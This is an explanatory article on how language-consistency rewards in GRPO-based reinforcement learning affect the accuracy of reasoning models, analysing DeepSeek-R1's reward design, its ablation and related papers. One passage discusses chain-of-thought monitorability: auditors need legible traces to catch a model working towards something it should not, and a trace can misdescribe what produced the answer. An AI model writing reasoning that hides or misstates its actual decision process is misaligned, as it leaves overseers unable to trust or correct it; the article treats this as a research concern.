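# Accuracy costs of language-consistency rewards in reinforcement learning for reasoning models

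## Language mixing and the reward against it

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Multilingual models sometimes use two or more languages within one trace, which researchers call language mixing.

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) includes a trace from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model by Alibaba's Qwen team. The problem, written in Chinese, is to find the polar coordinates of the point (0, 3). The trace begins in Chinese with the two conversion formulas. When the model reaches the difficulty with x = 0, it writes 因为除法会undefined ("because the division becomes undefined"). The next line starts in English ("given point is (0,3), so x=0 and y=3") and returns to Chinese partway through. The model switches languages several more times, and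 its answer, (3, π/2), is correct.

The mathematics in that trace is correct, but someone who reads only Chinese or only English cannot follow all of it. Developers can train a model not to mix languages by adding a language-consistency reward, a term in the training signal that favours traces in a specified target language. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this for its R1 model and reported a slight loss of performance. How large is that loss, and what causes it?

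Li and colleagues sorted the language switches they saw in QwQ-32B-Preview into four kinds. The most common is a switch to a short phrase that is more exact or more compact in the other language. For example, "undefined" takes one token (a word or part of a word that the model processes as a unit), while its Chinese equivalents take two. The second and third kinds are English technical terms, such as "Pythagorean identity", and stock phrases, such as "wait a minute" or "Final Answer". In the fourth, the model gets stuck and switches entirely to the other language, but often still fails to solve the problem. On MATH500, a set of 500 school and early undergraduate math problems, the model mixed languages in 77.4% of its responses to Chinese prompts but only 0.6% of its responses to English ones.

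Mixing can also be a stage in language drift, a more complete shift over the course of training from the prompt's language to another, usually English. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B Instruct, a small model from Meta, on grade-school arithmetic problems translated into Ukrainian. It measured the target word ratio, the share of words in a trace that belong to the target language, by removing the mathematics and sorting the remaining words by script. On the Ukrainian test set, the ratio fell from about 83% to 0.3%, while accuracy rose from about 54% to 71%.

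### Training on correct answers

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an attempt, some procedure assigns it a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, the reward comes from a check that a program can run. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that for mathematics problems, DeepSeek compared the model's final answer with a reference answer and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, it ran the code against test cases. The model also earned a format reward for using tags to separate its reasoning from its answer, but the reasoning itself was not graded.

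The algorithm DeepSeek used is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question it samples a group of complete responses, called rollouts, from the current model. DeepSeek sampled 16 per question, with 32 questions to a training step. Each rollout i gets a reward r_i, and GRPO converts it into an advantage by comparing it with the other rollouts to the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

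Here μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ their standard deviation. Ignoring the format reward, suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct rollouts and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. To keep the steps small, a clip limits how far one update can move a token's probability, and a penalty discourages departing from a reference copy of the model.

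The language of the trace doesn't affect this calculation. A correct rollout gets +1.73 whether it is in Chinese, English or a mix of the two. Earlier stages of training usually put some pressure on the model to stick to one language. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates curated responses that are mostly in one language, and human raters tend to prefer such text too. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning for R1-Zero, the predecessor of R1, because it wanted the model to find its own ways of reasoning. The resulting model mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek suggests the cause is the base model, whose training text was mostly in those two languages.

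A reward that ignores language can still indirectly change which language a model reasons in. The advantage applies to every token of a rollout, including the tokens that determine which language comes next. If English traces reach the right answer more often than Korean ones, English tokens receive positive advantages more often, the next batch of rollouts contains more English, and the shift reinforces itself. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* gives this account of a small Qwen model trained on Korean problems.

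Li and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in successive checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter model during GRPO training. At the start, 25% of its responses to a set of English problems mixed languages, and these scored 0.44 on average, against 0.28 for the monolingual ones. By step 1,800 every response was mixed. Li and colleagues write that mixed responses did better "consistently", but at step 1,200 the monolingual responses scored higher, 0.61 to 0.56. The reported percentages fit a sample of 64 responses per checkpoint. If that was the sample size, only nine responses at step 1,200 were monolingual, so neither this exception nor the overall pattern is strong evidence.

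The broader claim that RLVR is the stage that produces mixing is plausible but not settled. On Chinese prompts, Li and colleagues found mixing in 77.4% of responses from QwQ-32B-Preview and 8.8% from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had only the earlier kinds of training. The DeepSeek models fit the claim less well. R1-Zero, trained without a language reward, mixed languages in 10.9% of responses, while R1, trained with one, did so in 27.1%, the reverse of what DeepSeek describes. Li and colleagues suspect this discrepancy comes from their decoding method, which always took the most probable next token, whereas DeepSeek used random sampling. They also acknowledge that the models they compared differ in more than one stage of training.

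DeepSeek's and Qwen's models mix languages, and TechSpot covered reports in January 2025 that OpenAI's o1 also switched languages partway through its reasoning.

### The language-consistency reward

For R1, DeepSeek put language into the reward. The new term is a simple fraction:

$$\text{Reward}_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of target-language words in the trace}}{\text{number of words in the trace}}$$

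An 800-word trace with 760 words in the target language scores 0.95. DeepSeek added this score directly to the final reward for both reasoning problems and other tasks, so greater consistency raises the reward whether or not the answer is right.

Other developers have designed the reward term differently. *LANG* (2026) uses the same advantage formula but gives a rollout a reward of 1 only if the trace and answer are both in the question's language, the format is correct and the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise. Both designs are called "language-consistency rewards", but there is no reason to expect them to reduce accuracy by the same amount.

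DeepSeek used other measures against language mixing besides the reward. Before reinforcement learning, it fine-tuned the model on a few thousand cleaned-up traces and had another of its models translate the reasoning into the language of the question. Later, it removed mixed-language traces from further fine-tuning data. Comparing the finished R1 with R1-Zero therefore cannot isolate the effect of the reward.

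DeepSeek justifies the reward as a concession to human preference for readable text, writing that mixed responses "can disrupt comprehension and reduce user satisfaction". Instructing the model in the prompt to use one language may not be a reliable substitute. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that when models were told to reason and answer in a given language, reasoning models complied less as the problems got harder, while models without reasoning training stayed fairly stable. The paper also tested two models that could reason in any language but had to answer in the requested one. On the hardest problems, one of them, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, fell below 90% consistency in its answers for six of eight languages, so even users who never open the trace may still get a reply in the wrong language.

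People who check a model's reasoning, for instance to catch it working towards something it should not do, also need readable traces. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) raises the concern that heavy training on outcomes alone may remove any incentive to produce legible text. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) distinguishes two requirements: a trace should be legible to an outside auditor, and it should faithfully reflect how the model reached its decision. Standard RLVR optimises neither directly. A language-consistency reward promotes legibility but has no obvious effect on faithfulness, since a trace written entirely in Chinese can still misdescribe what produced the answer. The gain in legibility also depends on the reader. An automated monitor that handles both Chinese and English probably loses much less from mixing than a human auditor does.

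Not all researchers want a model's reasoning trace to be in the prompt's language. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) points out that DeepSeek and those who followed it count such a trace as success, while much work on prompting and distillation counts English reasoning as success and a return to the prompt's language as failure. The accuracy lost to a language-consistency reward is a problem only for people with the first goal.

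### Explanations and comparisons

The cost has three possible explanations. The capacity explanation is that the model reasons less well in the target language than in the language it would otherwise use. The search explanation is that the model has access to fewer ways of solving a problem in one language than in several. The measurement explanation is that some or all of the apparent cost comes from noise, test design or scoring.

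These explanations can all be partly true, and studying finished traces does little to separate them. Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, analysed more than 80,000 traces and found that correct answers were associated with both English-dominated reasoning, which fits the capacity explanation, and a more even mix of languages, which fits the search explanation. Dense switching was associated with wrong answers. These correlations don't show whether mixing helped or was just more common with easier problems and stronger models. Experiments that intervene on the language are more informative, but they take three forms that are easily confused.

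In the comparison closest to DeepSeek's decision, researchers train the same starting model twice on the same problems, once with the language-consistency reward and once without it. The model trained without the reward can use any language or mixture of languages, so the difference in accuracy includes all the accuracy lost to the restriction. The model trained with it has a full training run to get better at reasoning in the target language.

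*GRPO Beyond English* (2026) compares models rewarded for reasoning in the prompt's language with models rewarded for reasoning in English. Neither set is free to mix languages, so the comparison helps a developer who must choose between the two languages, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by adding a language reward to a run that had none.

Comparing forced with free decoding requires no new training. Li and colleagues used constrained decoding to block every token of the unwanted language as an already trained model generated text. Because the model's weights are the same with and without the block, any difference must come from the block. But the model never trained under such a block, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a hard constraint may lower accuracy by itself, apart from any loss of useful mixing. Asking for a language in the prompt is a gentler version of the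 same test. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) reviews work finding that this also tends to lower accuracy, most of all in languages with little training data.

Researchers do not always separate the effects of training rewards from those of constrained decoding. Li and colleagues cite DeepSeek's accuracy loss from training with a language-consistency reward as support for the idea that mixing languages helps a model reason, then test that idea with constrained decoding. That is a reasonable step from observation to experiment, but a developer cannot infer from a drop under constrained decoding how much a training reward would lower accuracy.

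The accuracy cost is the difference, in percentage points, between a language-constrained model and a stated comparison model. In an invented example, a model scores 70% on a Thai test after ordinary RLVR, 66% if the training also rewards Thai traces, and 69% if it rewards English traces instead. Blocking every language except Thai when the ordinary model generates text lowers its score to 58%. The cost of reasoning in Thai is then 4 points compared with no language reward, 3 points compared with an English reward, and 12 points when constrained decoding is applied to the ordinary model.

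## What the reward's arithmetic predicts

The reward formulas are enough to work out, before training a model, which rollouts GRPO would reinforce and roughly how large the language-consistency bonus must be before the model gets more reward by giving up English, but not how much accuracy it would then lose.

### A group of four rollouts

Suppose GRPO samples four rollouts for one question, two correct and two wrong. In each pair, one trace is entirely in the target language and the other is only 60% in that language. If the reward depends only on correctness, the rollouts score 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones get −1, whatever their language.

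*DeepSeek-R1* adds the target word ratio to the reward with no coefficient. The four rewards become 2.0, 1.6, 1.0 and 0.6, with a mean of 1.3 and a standard deviation of about 0.54:

- correct, 100% target language: +1.30
- correct, 60%: +0.56
- wrong, 100%: −0.56
- wrong, 60%: −1.30

GRPO still reinforces the correct mixed trace, but only a little more than half as strongly as before, and it discourages the wrong monolingual trace about half as strongly. Correctness still determines the sign of every advantage here, because a 40-point difference in the ratio changes the reward less than a correct answer does.

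That changes if the off-target traces are entirely in English and so have a ratio of 0. The rewards are then 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so a correct English answer gets the same advantage as a wrong target-language answer. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training image-captioning models with several rewards, proves more generally that GRPO's advantage depends on a rollout's separate rewards only through their weighted sum.

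If the model gets a question wrong all four times, with target word ratios of 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9, a correctness reward alone gives four zeros and no update. With the ratio added, the mean is 0.95 and the standard deviation 0.05, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A 10-point difference in language then produces as strong an update as the difference between right and wrong did in the first group. *Two is better than one* (2026) describes more generally how the reward that varies more dominates the combined signal when training adds two rewards before normalising them. In this group correctness doesn't vary, so language alone determines the update. The same happens when every answer is right.

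These updates don't necessarily harm accuracy, since the model would otherwise have learned nothing from such groups. But they change the same weights it uses to solve problems, and they could make up much of the training signal if the training set has many very hard or very easy questions.

How much this matters depends on whether the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation. *GRPO Beyond English* subtracts the group mean but does not divide, so the advantages in the all-wrong example would be only ±0.05, against ±0.5 for a group split evenly between right and wrong answers. But leaving out the division can also keep a model from learning one of its rewards. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Without the division, the model learned correct calls as well as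 it did with the paper's own method, which normalises each reward separately, but it failed to converge on the format. A language reward with little variation could go unlearned in the same way.

### Three forms of the reward

Let w be the bonus for a trace fully in the target language, measured against a reward of 1 for a correct answer. In DeepSeek's added form, w = 1 and the bonus is proportional to the share of words in the target language. *GRPO Beyond English* uses w = 0.5 and gives the bonus only when the answer is correct. *Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes LANG, which uses the all-or-nothing form, rewarding only rollouts that are correct, well formatted and in the right language.

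The table applies all three to the first group. The last two columns treat the 60% traces as failing the language check. The table omits format rewards, and every column divides by the standard deviation to make the columns comparable.

| Rollout | Correctness only | Added, w = 1 | Only if correct, w = 0.5 | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100% | +1.00 | +1.30 | +1.35 | +1.73 |
| Correct, 60% | +1.00 | +0.56 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
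| Wrong, 100% | −1.00 | −0.56 | −0.96 | −0.58 |
| Wrong, 60% | −1.00 | −1.30 | −0.96 | −0.58 |

The correct-only form treats the two wrong answers alike, and a group with only wrong answers produces no update. Liu and colleagues recommend this kind of condition whenever one reward is much easier to earn than another. They found that a model often optimizes for the easier reward regardless of the weights, and that giving the easier reward only when the harder goal is met works better than raising the harder goal's weight. They tested this with accuracy and response length, so applying it to language is an inference, but it seems reasonable because a model that writes fluent Thai can earn the language bonus on a problem it cannot solve.

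The all-or-nothing form penalizes mixing the most. It gives the correct mixed trace the same advantage as the two wrong ones, so GRPO makes a method that worked less likely. If the search explanation is right and mixing gives access to useful solution paths, this form should reduce accuracy more than the other two.

An all-or-nothing reward can also leave the model with very little to learn from. *GRPO Beyond English* used its prompt-language reward only where at least 2.5% of a model's initial traces were in the prompt's language, and it sampled eight rollouts per question. At exactly 2.5%, about 18% of groups would contain at least one target-language trace. If 60% of those traces were correct, only about 11% of groups would contain a rollout that earns any reward, and the rest would produce no update. Fan and colleagues address this by first fine-tuning on target-language examples, then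 adding partial solutions to the prompt and withdrawing them as training proceeds.

The forms also treat small amounts of mixing differently. Under DeepSeek's ratio, 20 English words in an 800-word trace reduce the reward by 0.025, so including them increases the expected reward if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 2.5 percentage points. A program that assigns one language to the whole trace would probably still label it as the target language, in which case those 20 words would not reduce the reward. Such a check allows the short technical phrases that make up much of the mixing in QwQ's traces, but a trace that mixes enough to change the label loses the entire bonus.

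Mistral used a much smaller language bonus than DeepSeek when it trained its first reasoning model. According to *Magistral* (2025), a response earned 0.1 for following the required format, another 0.9 for a correct answer, and a further 0.1 if the problem, trace and answer were all in the same language. A classifier judged the language after formulas and code were removed. The report mentions no requirement that the answer be correct to earn the language bonus, so this is the added form, with w = 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11.

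Mistral also normalises advantages over a larger batch of rollouts instead of within each group. In an all-wrong group where two rollouts earn the language bonus and two don't, the advantages before that normalisation are ±0.05, compared with ±0.45 in a group split evenly between right and wrong answers. The language bonus still produces an update, but a much weaker one than under DeepSeek's formula. *Magistral* reports that the model followed the user's language with little switching and maintained its performance on reasoning tasks. But Mistral had translated only 10% of its English problems into other languages, so a loss confined to those languages might barely show in an overall score.

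### When a model abandons English

Suppose a model can write a trace either entirely in English or entirely in the target language, and that its chances of a correct answer are p_E and p_T. With a correctness reward alone, an English trace earns p_E on average and a target-language trace p_T, so training favours English whenever p_E is larger. The added form raises the average for the target language to p_T + w. The target language then earns more if

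$$w > p_E - p_T$$

Under the correct-only form, a target-language trace earns 1 + w when it is right and nothing when it is wrong, which averages p_T(1 + w). It earns more than English if

$$p_T(1+w) > p_E, \quad\text{or}\quad w > \frac{p_E}{p_T} - 1$$

The all-or-nothing form has no threshold. An English trace earns nothing, so the target language is ahead as long as p_T is above zero.

In the Ukrainian experiment in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, the model was right 71% of the time once it had switched almost entirely to English, which gives a p_E of 0.71. If we assume it could reach 60% in Ukrainian, the bonus would have to exceed 0.11 in the added form, or 0.18 in the correct-only form, for Ukrainian to earn more expected reward than English. Using the 54% it scored before training, when it answered mostly in Ukrainian, raises these thresholds to 0.17 and 0.31.

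The recipes differ widely in how their bonuses compare with these thresholds. DeepSeek's w = 1 is at least as large as any possible gap between two success rates, so English can never earn more. With Mistral's 0.11, the two languages would earn almost the same reward in the 71% and 60% case. The bonus in *GRPO Beyond English* has less effect than its nominal 0.5 suggests, because a correct answer in the right format earns a second bonus of 0.5 in any language. Such an answer therefore earns 1.5 in English and 2.0 in the target language, which makes the effective w one third. English would earn more if the target-language success rate fell below three quarters of the English one, or about 53% in the Ukrainian case.

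Both conditions assume that training follows the average reward. GRPO does so only approximately when it divides by the standard deviation. In the simplest case, a group has two rollouts, one in English and one in the target language, and normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference in their rewards. With a small added bonus, the target-language rollout gets the higher reward unless only the English one is right, which happens 0.71 × 0.40, or 28%, of the time if the two outcomes are independent. So in groups of two, any positive bonus favours the target language, even one far below 0.11.

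Larger groups mostly remove this effect on questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. It remains in groups where the answers are all right or all wrong, because normalisation magnifies small language differences there. A bonus somewhat below the calculated threshold may therefore be enough in practice. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) measured a related distortion with a bonus for diverse answers. Dividing by the standard deviation shifted the balance that training settles on between two answers by as much as 0.19.

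The conditions also predict the direction of drift but not its speed. With no language bonus, any advantage for English should eventually cause drift. Yet *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Korean grade-school problems for 2,000 steps, and the model's traces on such problems were still 94% Korean. When the training set included harder problems, the Korean share after the same number of steps was 14.5%, and accuracy was 47.5% instead of 43.1%. This fits the arithmetic if harder problems widen the gap between p_E and p_T, though the paper doesn't measure the two rates separately.

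A model also has to sample English traces before GRPO can reinforce them. In the Ukrainian experiment, lowering the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.8, which makes unlikely words rarer, kept about 81% of the words in Ukrainian with no language reward, but accuracy reached 65.6% instead of 70.9%.

### Why the sign is predictable and the size isn't

Adding a language term to the reward cannot raise the best accuracy that training could in principle reach. Let J be a model's average accuracy on the training problems and L its average language consistency. Ordinary RLVR aims for the model with the highest J, while RLVR with the language term aims for the one with the highest J + wL, where w is the term's weight. The second model may be as accurate as the first, but it can't be more accurate, because the first has the highest J by definition.

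This says nothing about how much accuracy the second model gives up. If some model reasons entirely in the target language and matches the best accuracy available, the loss is zero. The definitions do set an upper limit. Call the most accurate model π* and the one with the highest combined reward π_w. The combined reward of π_w is at least as high as that of π*, and rearranging gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_w) \le w\,[L(\pi_w) - L(\pi^*)]$$

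The accuracy loss is at most w times the gain in consistency. If consistency rises from 0 to 100%, accuracy can fall by at most 11 points with Mistral's bonus. With DeepSeek's, the limit is 100 points, which rules nothing out. Under the correct-only form with w = 0.5, the model keeps at least two thirds of the best accuracy. The all-or-nothing form guarantees no minimum accuracy.

A real run stops long before it finds the best possible model, so its result can differ in either direction from what this argument predicts. A language reward might help by preventing garbled or repetitive text early on, or it might interfere with learning to solve problems. Liu and colleagues saw something like the second outcome when they trained a model with GRPO on accuracy and length together. Its correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps. The argument also applies only to the problems and scoring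 used in training. In Fan and colleagues' tests outside mathematics, GRPO with a language reward beat plain GRPO on three of four benchmarks. This doesn't contradict the argument, because training had not optimised either model for those tasks.

One trained model also gives only one point on the trade-off between accuracy and consistency. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* proposes treating the two as separate objectives and finding the best accuracy attainable at each level of consistency, instead of fixing their relative weight in advance.

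### What each explanation predicts

The arithmetic is the same under the capacity, search and measurement explanations, but they make different predictions about how the loss should behave.

| Observation | Capacity explanation | Search explanation | Measurement explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@k as k grows | Gap narrows, unless some problems are out of reach in the target language | Gap persists or widens | No consistent pattern if the cause is noise |
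| Low-resource target language | Larger cost | No fixed relation to resources | Cost follows the quality of translation and scoring |
| Longer training | Cost shrinks if practice improves target-language reasoning | Cost persists, because the other paths remain closed | Gap varies between runs and checkpoints without a trend |
| Lifting the constraint at test time | Accuracy recovers when the model uses its stronger language | Accuracy recovers when the model can mix languages | Little average change |

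A hypothetical test of 100 problems illustrates the pass@k prediction. An unrestricted model solves each problem on half its attempts, so its pass@1 is 50%. With eight independent attempts, it solves almost every problem at least once, for a pass@8 of 99.6%. If a restricted model is slightly less reliable and solves each problem on 48% of its attempts, its pass@8 is 99.5%, almost the same as the unrestricted model's. Another restricted model solves 80 of the problems on 60% of its attempts and never solves the other 20. Its pass@1 is also 48%, but its pass@8 is only 80%.

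But a gap that persists at high k would not prove the search explanation. A model that knows too little Swahili to follow a geometry problem lacks capacity, and it will fail no matter how many times it tries. A larger accuracy loss in low-resource languages does not prove the capacity explanation either. Translators probably make more mistakes in those languages, and answer-checking programs may handle their number formats less well, so measurement errors could produce the same ranking.

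Another reason longer training is hard to interpret is that the unrestricted comparison model also keeps improving, so the gap can grow even while the restricted model gets better at reasoning in the target language. If the unrestricted model drifts into using only English, it loses any advantage it had from searching in several languages, and the gap should then shrink if the search explanation is right.

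A model trained to write in Thai will usually keep doing so after the constraint is lifted, so researchers have to prompt it to use English or start its trace in English. If accuracy then returns to the level of the comparison model, the reward did not damage the model's reasoning ability. If it doesn't, the training may have weakened the model's reasoning more generally, or the model may just have had too little recent training in English.

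Restricting a model to its strongest language would better distinguish the capacity explanation from the search explanation. If a model reasons best in English, the capacity explanation predicts that an English-only rule won't reduce its accuracy, while the search explanation predicts that it will, provided the model would otherwise have used other languages.

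## DeepSeek's own ablation

DeepSeek measured how much the reward reduces accuracy with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a system to see what it contributes. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the experiment in appendix B.6. DeepSeek ran it on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B instead of R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The smaller model is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate reasoning traces produced while it was developing R1.

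DeepSeek compared about 5,000 steps of reinforcement learning on this model with and without the language-consistency reward. Language consistency gradually fell without the reward and held steady with it. DeepSeek reports that the rewarded version showed "comparable performance" on a mathematics benchmark and "slight degradation" on a coding benchmark, but gives no scores in the text.

The same text and figure appear in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the paper that *Nature* published later in 2025. The figure's labels identify the benchmarks as AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems.

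| Plot | Labelled range of the axis | Result with the reward, according to DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Language consistency | 0.86 to 1.00 | Stable, instead of declining |
| AIME accuracy | 45% to 62.5% | Comparable |
| LiveCodeBench pass@1 | 38% to 50% | Slightly worse |

If DeepSeek fitted the plot's axes to the data, consistency without the reward seems to have stayed above about 0.85. That is a mild decline compared with the Ukrainian experiment, where the model almost stopped using Ukrainian. The ablation therefore measures the accuracy lost by preventing a modest amount of mixing. That loss could be much smaller than the loss from keeping a model in a language it would otherwise stop using. The average also doesn't show what kind of mixing occurred. A value of 0.86 could come from English phrases scattered through every trace, or from one trace in seven being entirely in another language.

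On LiveCodeBench, the 7B model scored 37.6% before reinforcement learning, close to the bottom of the plot's axis. The improvement from training and the gap between the two versions both fit within about 12 points, so the coding loss is probably no more than a few points. The AIME plot is harder to interpret because its axis extends down to 45%, while DeepSeek's published AIME 2024 score for the model before reinforcement learning is 55.5%. Accuracy may have dipped during training, or DeepSeek may have used different test settings for the plot.

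Neither the text nor the caption mentions error bars or repeated runs. For its main comparison of R1 with other models, DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question on AIME and 8 on LiveCodeBench, and it marked statistically significant results in bold. For the ablation, it reports neither the number of answers sampled nor a significance test. On benchmarks this small, a slight difference could be noise.

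DeepSeek also doesn't specify the target language or the languages of the training problems. AIME and LiveCodeBench problems are normally in English, so if the target was the prompt's language, the benchmarks mostly tested reasoning in English, probably one of the model's strongest languages. The capacity explanation predicts little or no loss of accuracy in that case. A real coding loss would fit the search explanation better, but it could also come from how the reward counts words. DeepSeek doesn't say whether it removes code from a trace before counting, as Mistral did. If it doesn't, a Chinese trace containing a draft program could lose reward for the program's English keywords and variable names, and training would discourage drafting. That could lower coding scores without affecting mathematics scores, even if mixing languages didn't help reasoning.

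### The 7B model as a stand-in for R1

DeepSeek says it chose the 7B model because that model used the same cold-start data as R1 and also mixed languages during reinforcement learning. The first reason is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, where "cold-start data" means the few thousand traces on which DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 before reinforcement learning. Distilled models such as the 7B learned from about 800,000 examples, some 600,000 of them reasoning traces. DeepSeek may mean this larger set, which it also used at a later stage of R1's training.

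DeepSeek sampled the larger set's reasoning traces from a checkpoint trained with the language-consistency reward, then discarded the ones that mixed languages. Both versions in the ablation therefore started from a model that had learned from mostly monolingual traces, so even the version trained without the reward had inherited some of the reward's effect. A model without that earlier training would probably mix languages more, and might lose more accuracy when a reward stopped it from mixing.

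The ablation in B.6 also cannot have informed DeepSeek's decision to add the reward to R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, because the 7B model learned from the output of that stage. DeepSeek may have run earlier ablations, but B.6 is the one it cites for the loss in performance.

R1's larger size could make the accuracy loss either bigger or smaller than in the 7B model. R1 probably reasons better in both Chinese and English, which would reduce any loss due to weak ability in the target language. But it might also be better at using several languages at once, in which case restricting it to one would lower its accuracy more.

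### How the loss came to be attributed to R1

In the January 2025 preprint, DeepSeek reported the loss in a single sentence, which cited "ablation experiments" as showing a slight degradation in "the model's performance". DeepSeek did not name the model or the benchmarks, and the sentence appeared in its account of R1's training, so a reader would naturally assume that the model was R1. The later version keeps the sentence almost word for word but adds a reference to B.6. Readers of the preprint could not have learned from that sentence that the experiment used a 7B model or that mathematics was largely unaffected.

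Early commentary reflects this. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025), published the same month as the preprint, reports that rewards for language consistency "led to trade-offs in reasoning performance". *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (February 2025) describes the loss as a drop in the model's own performance and asks whether a model would do better if it could think in any language and have its output translated afterwards. Despite the details in B.6, *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (October 2026) still presents the loss as part of R1's training and does not mention the 7B model.

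In DeepSeek's ablation, adding the language-consistency reward to a small distilled model kept its language consistent, with little or no loss in mathematics and perhaps a small loss in coding. The ablation did not measure whether R1 lost accuracy, so it does not establish the common claim that R1 became less accurate because DeepSeek stopped it from mixing languages.

The ablation also doesn't show that mixing languages helped the 7B model reason. The updates that DeepSeek's formula produces from language alone could interfere with learning to program even if mixed-language traces were no better. B.6 doesn't report pass@k for larger k or a test in which the rewarded model could mix languages again. Either would help separate this interference from any harm caused by discouraging mixing.

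### Scores at each stage of R1's training

DeepSeek also published scores for intermediate versions of R1 itself, but these are weaker evidence about the reward's effect because several things changed between versions.

DeepSeek made Dev1 by fine-tuning its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on the cold-start traces. It then trained Dev1 with reinforcement learning, including the language-consistency reward, to get Dev2. It trained R1-Zero from the same base model using reinforcement learning alone. The table also includes the finished R1. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad for high-school students, and GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions. All scores are percentages.

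| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

Dev2, which was trained with the language reward, scores below R1-Zero, which was not, by 3.9 points on AIME, 14.2 on CNMO and 5.1 on GPQA Diamond. These gaps don't isolate the effect of the reward, because Dev1 was already 18.9 points below R1-Zero on AIME and 30.1 below on CNMO before DeepSeek applied any language reward. DeepSeek attributes Dev1's weaker reasoning to the small size of the cold-start set.

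Reinforcement learning with the reward then raised all four scores, by 15.0 points on AIME, 15.9 on CNMO, 4.6 on GPQA Diamond and 6.0 on LiveCodeBench. The gains might have been larger without the reward, but DeepSeek does not report training Dev1 without it for comparison.

DeepSeek also allowed R1-Zero longer responses during training. It capped them at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and then doubled the cap, which it credits with a significant jump in performance. It kept the lower cap throughout the stage that produced Dev2. DeepSeek also used more computation to train R1-Zero, about 101,000 GPU hours compared with about 41,000 for R1. Any of these differences could account for part of R1-Zero's lead.

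The reward alone also doesn't explain the pattern across subjects. Dev2 beats R1-Zero by 13.5 points on LiveCodeBench, but in DeepSeek's ablation the 7B model did worse at coding with the reward, while its mathematics performance held up. To explain the gap between R1-Zero and Dev2, the reward would have had to hurt mathematics and help coding. It also isn't certain that R1-Zero mixed languages more than R1, since Li and colleagues measured the reverse.

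DeepSeek trained the finished R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base rather than from Dev2. It fine-tuned the base model on the set of 800,000 examples, then ran a final stage of reinforcement learning that again included the language reward. Any harm the reward had done to Dev2's weights could reach R1 only through the traces in that set, and DeepSeek kept only traces with correct answers.

R1 scored 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero on AIME and 15.9 points higher on LiveCodeBench, but 9.3 points lower on CNMO and 4.3 points lower on GPQA Diamond. Early readers saw a larger lead on AIME because the R1-Zero score then in circulation was 71.0%. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1* repeats that score. The later figure, 77.9%, is 6.9 points higher, a difference larger than the AIME gap between R1-Zero and Dev2.

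### DeepSeek's reasons and later models

DeepSeek accepted the loss for readability, but it offers little evidence of how much readers gain. The ablation tracks the share of target-language words and includes no human ratings of the traces. DeepSeek also trained a helpfulness reward model on preference judgments between pairs of responses, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. It applied the helpfulness score only to the final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning, so those scores provide little evidence about whether people prefer a consistent trace.

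The decision still seems reasonable for a model used mainly in Chinese and English, if the reward really does reduce coding performance only slightly. The case is less clear for other languages, since DeepSeek lists language mixing as a remaining limitation of R1 when users write in them, and the ablation doesn't report separate results for them.

The limitations listed in the conclusion of *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) are narrower world knowledge than leading closed models, longer traces for the same quality of output, and weaker performance on complex tasks. Language mixing is not among them. DeepSeek may have had the problem under control, or it may just have considered other shortcomings more important.

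*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the next generation of models, for which DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding. DeepSeek used GRPO with settings close to those in its earlier work and applied different length penalties to produce models that reason for longer or shorter. The description of this training mentions neither a language-consistency reward nor an accuracy cost from one. This omission is weak evidence that DeepSeek dropped the reward, because DeepSeek adapted the V3.2 training process and may have described only the changes.

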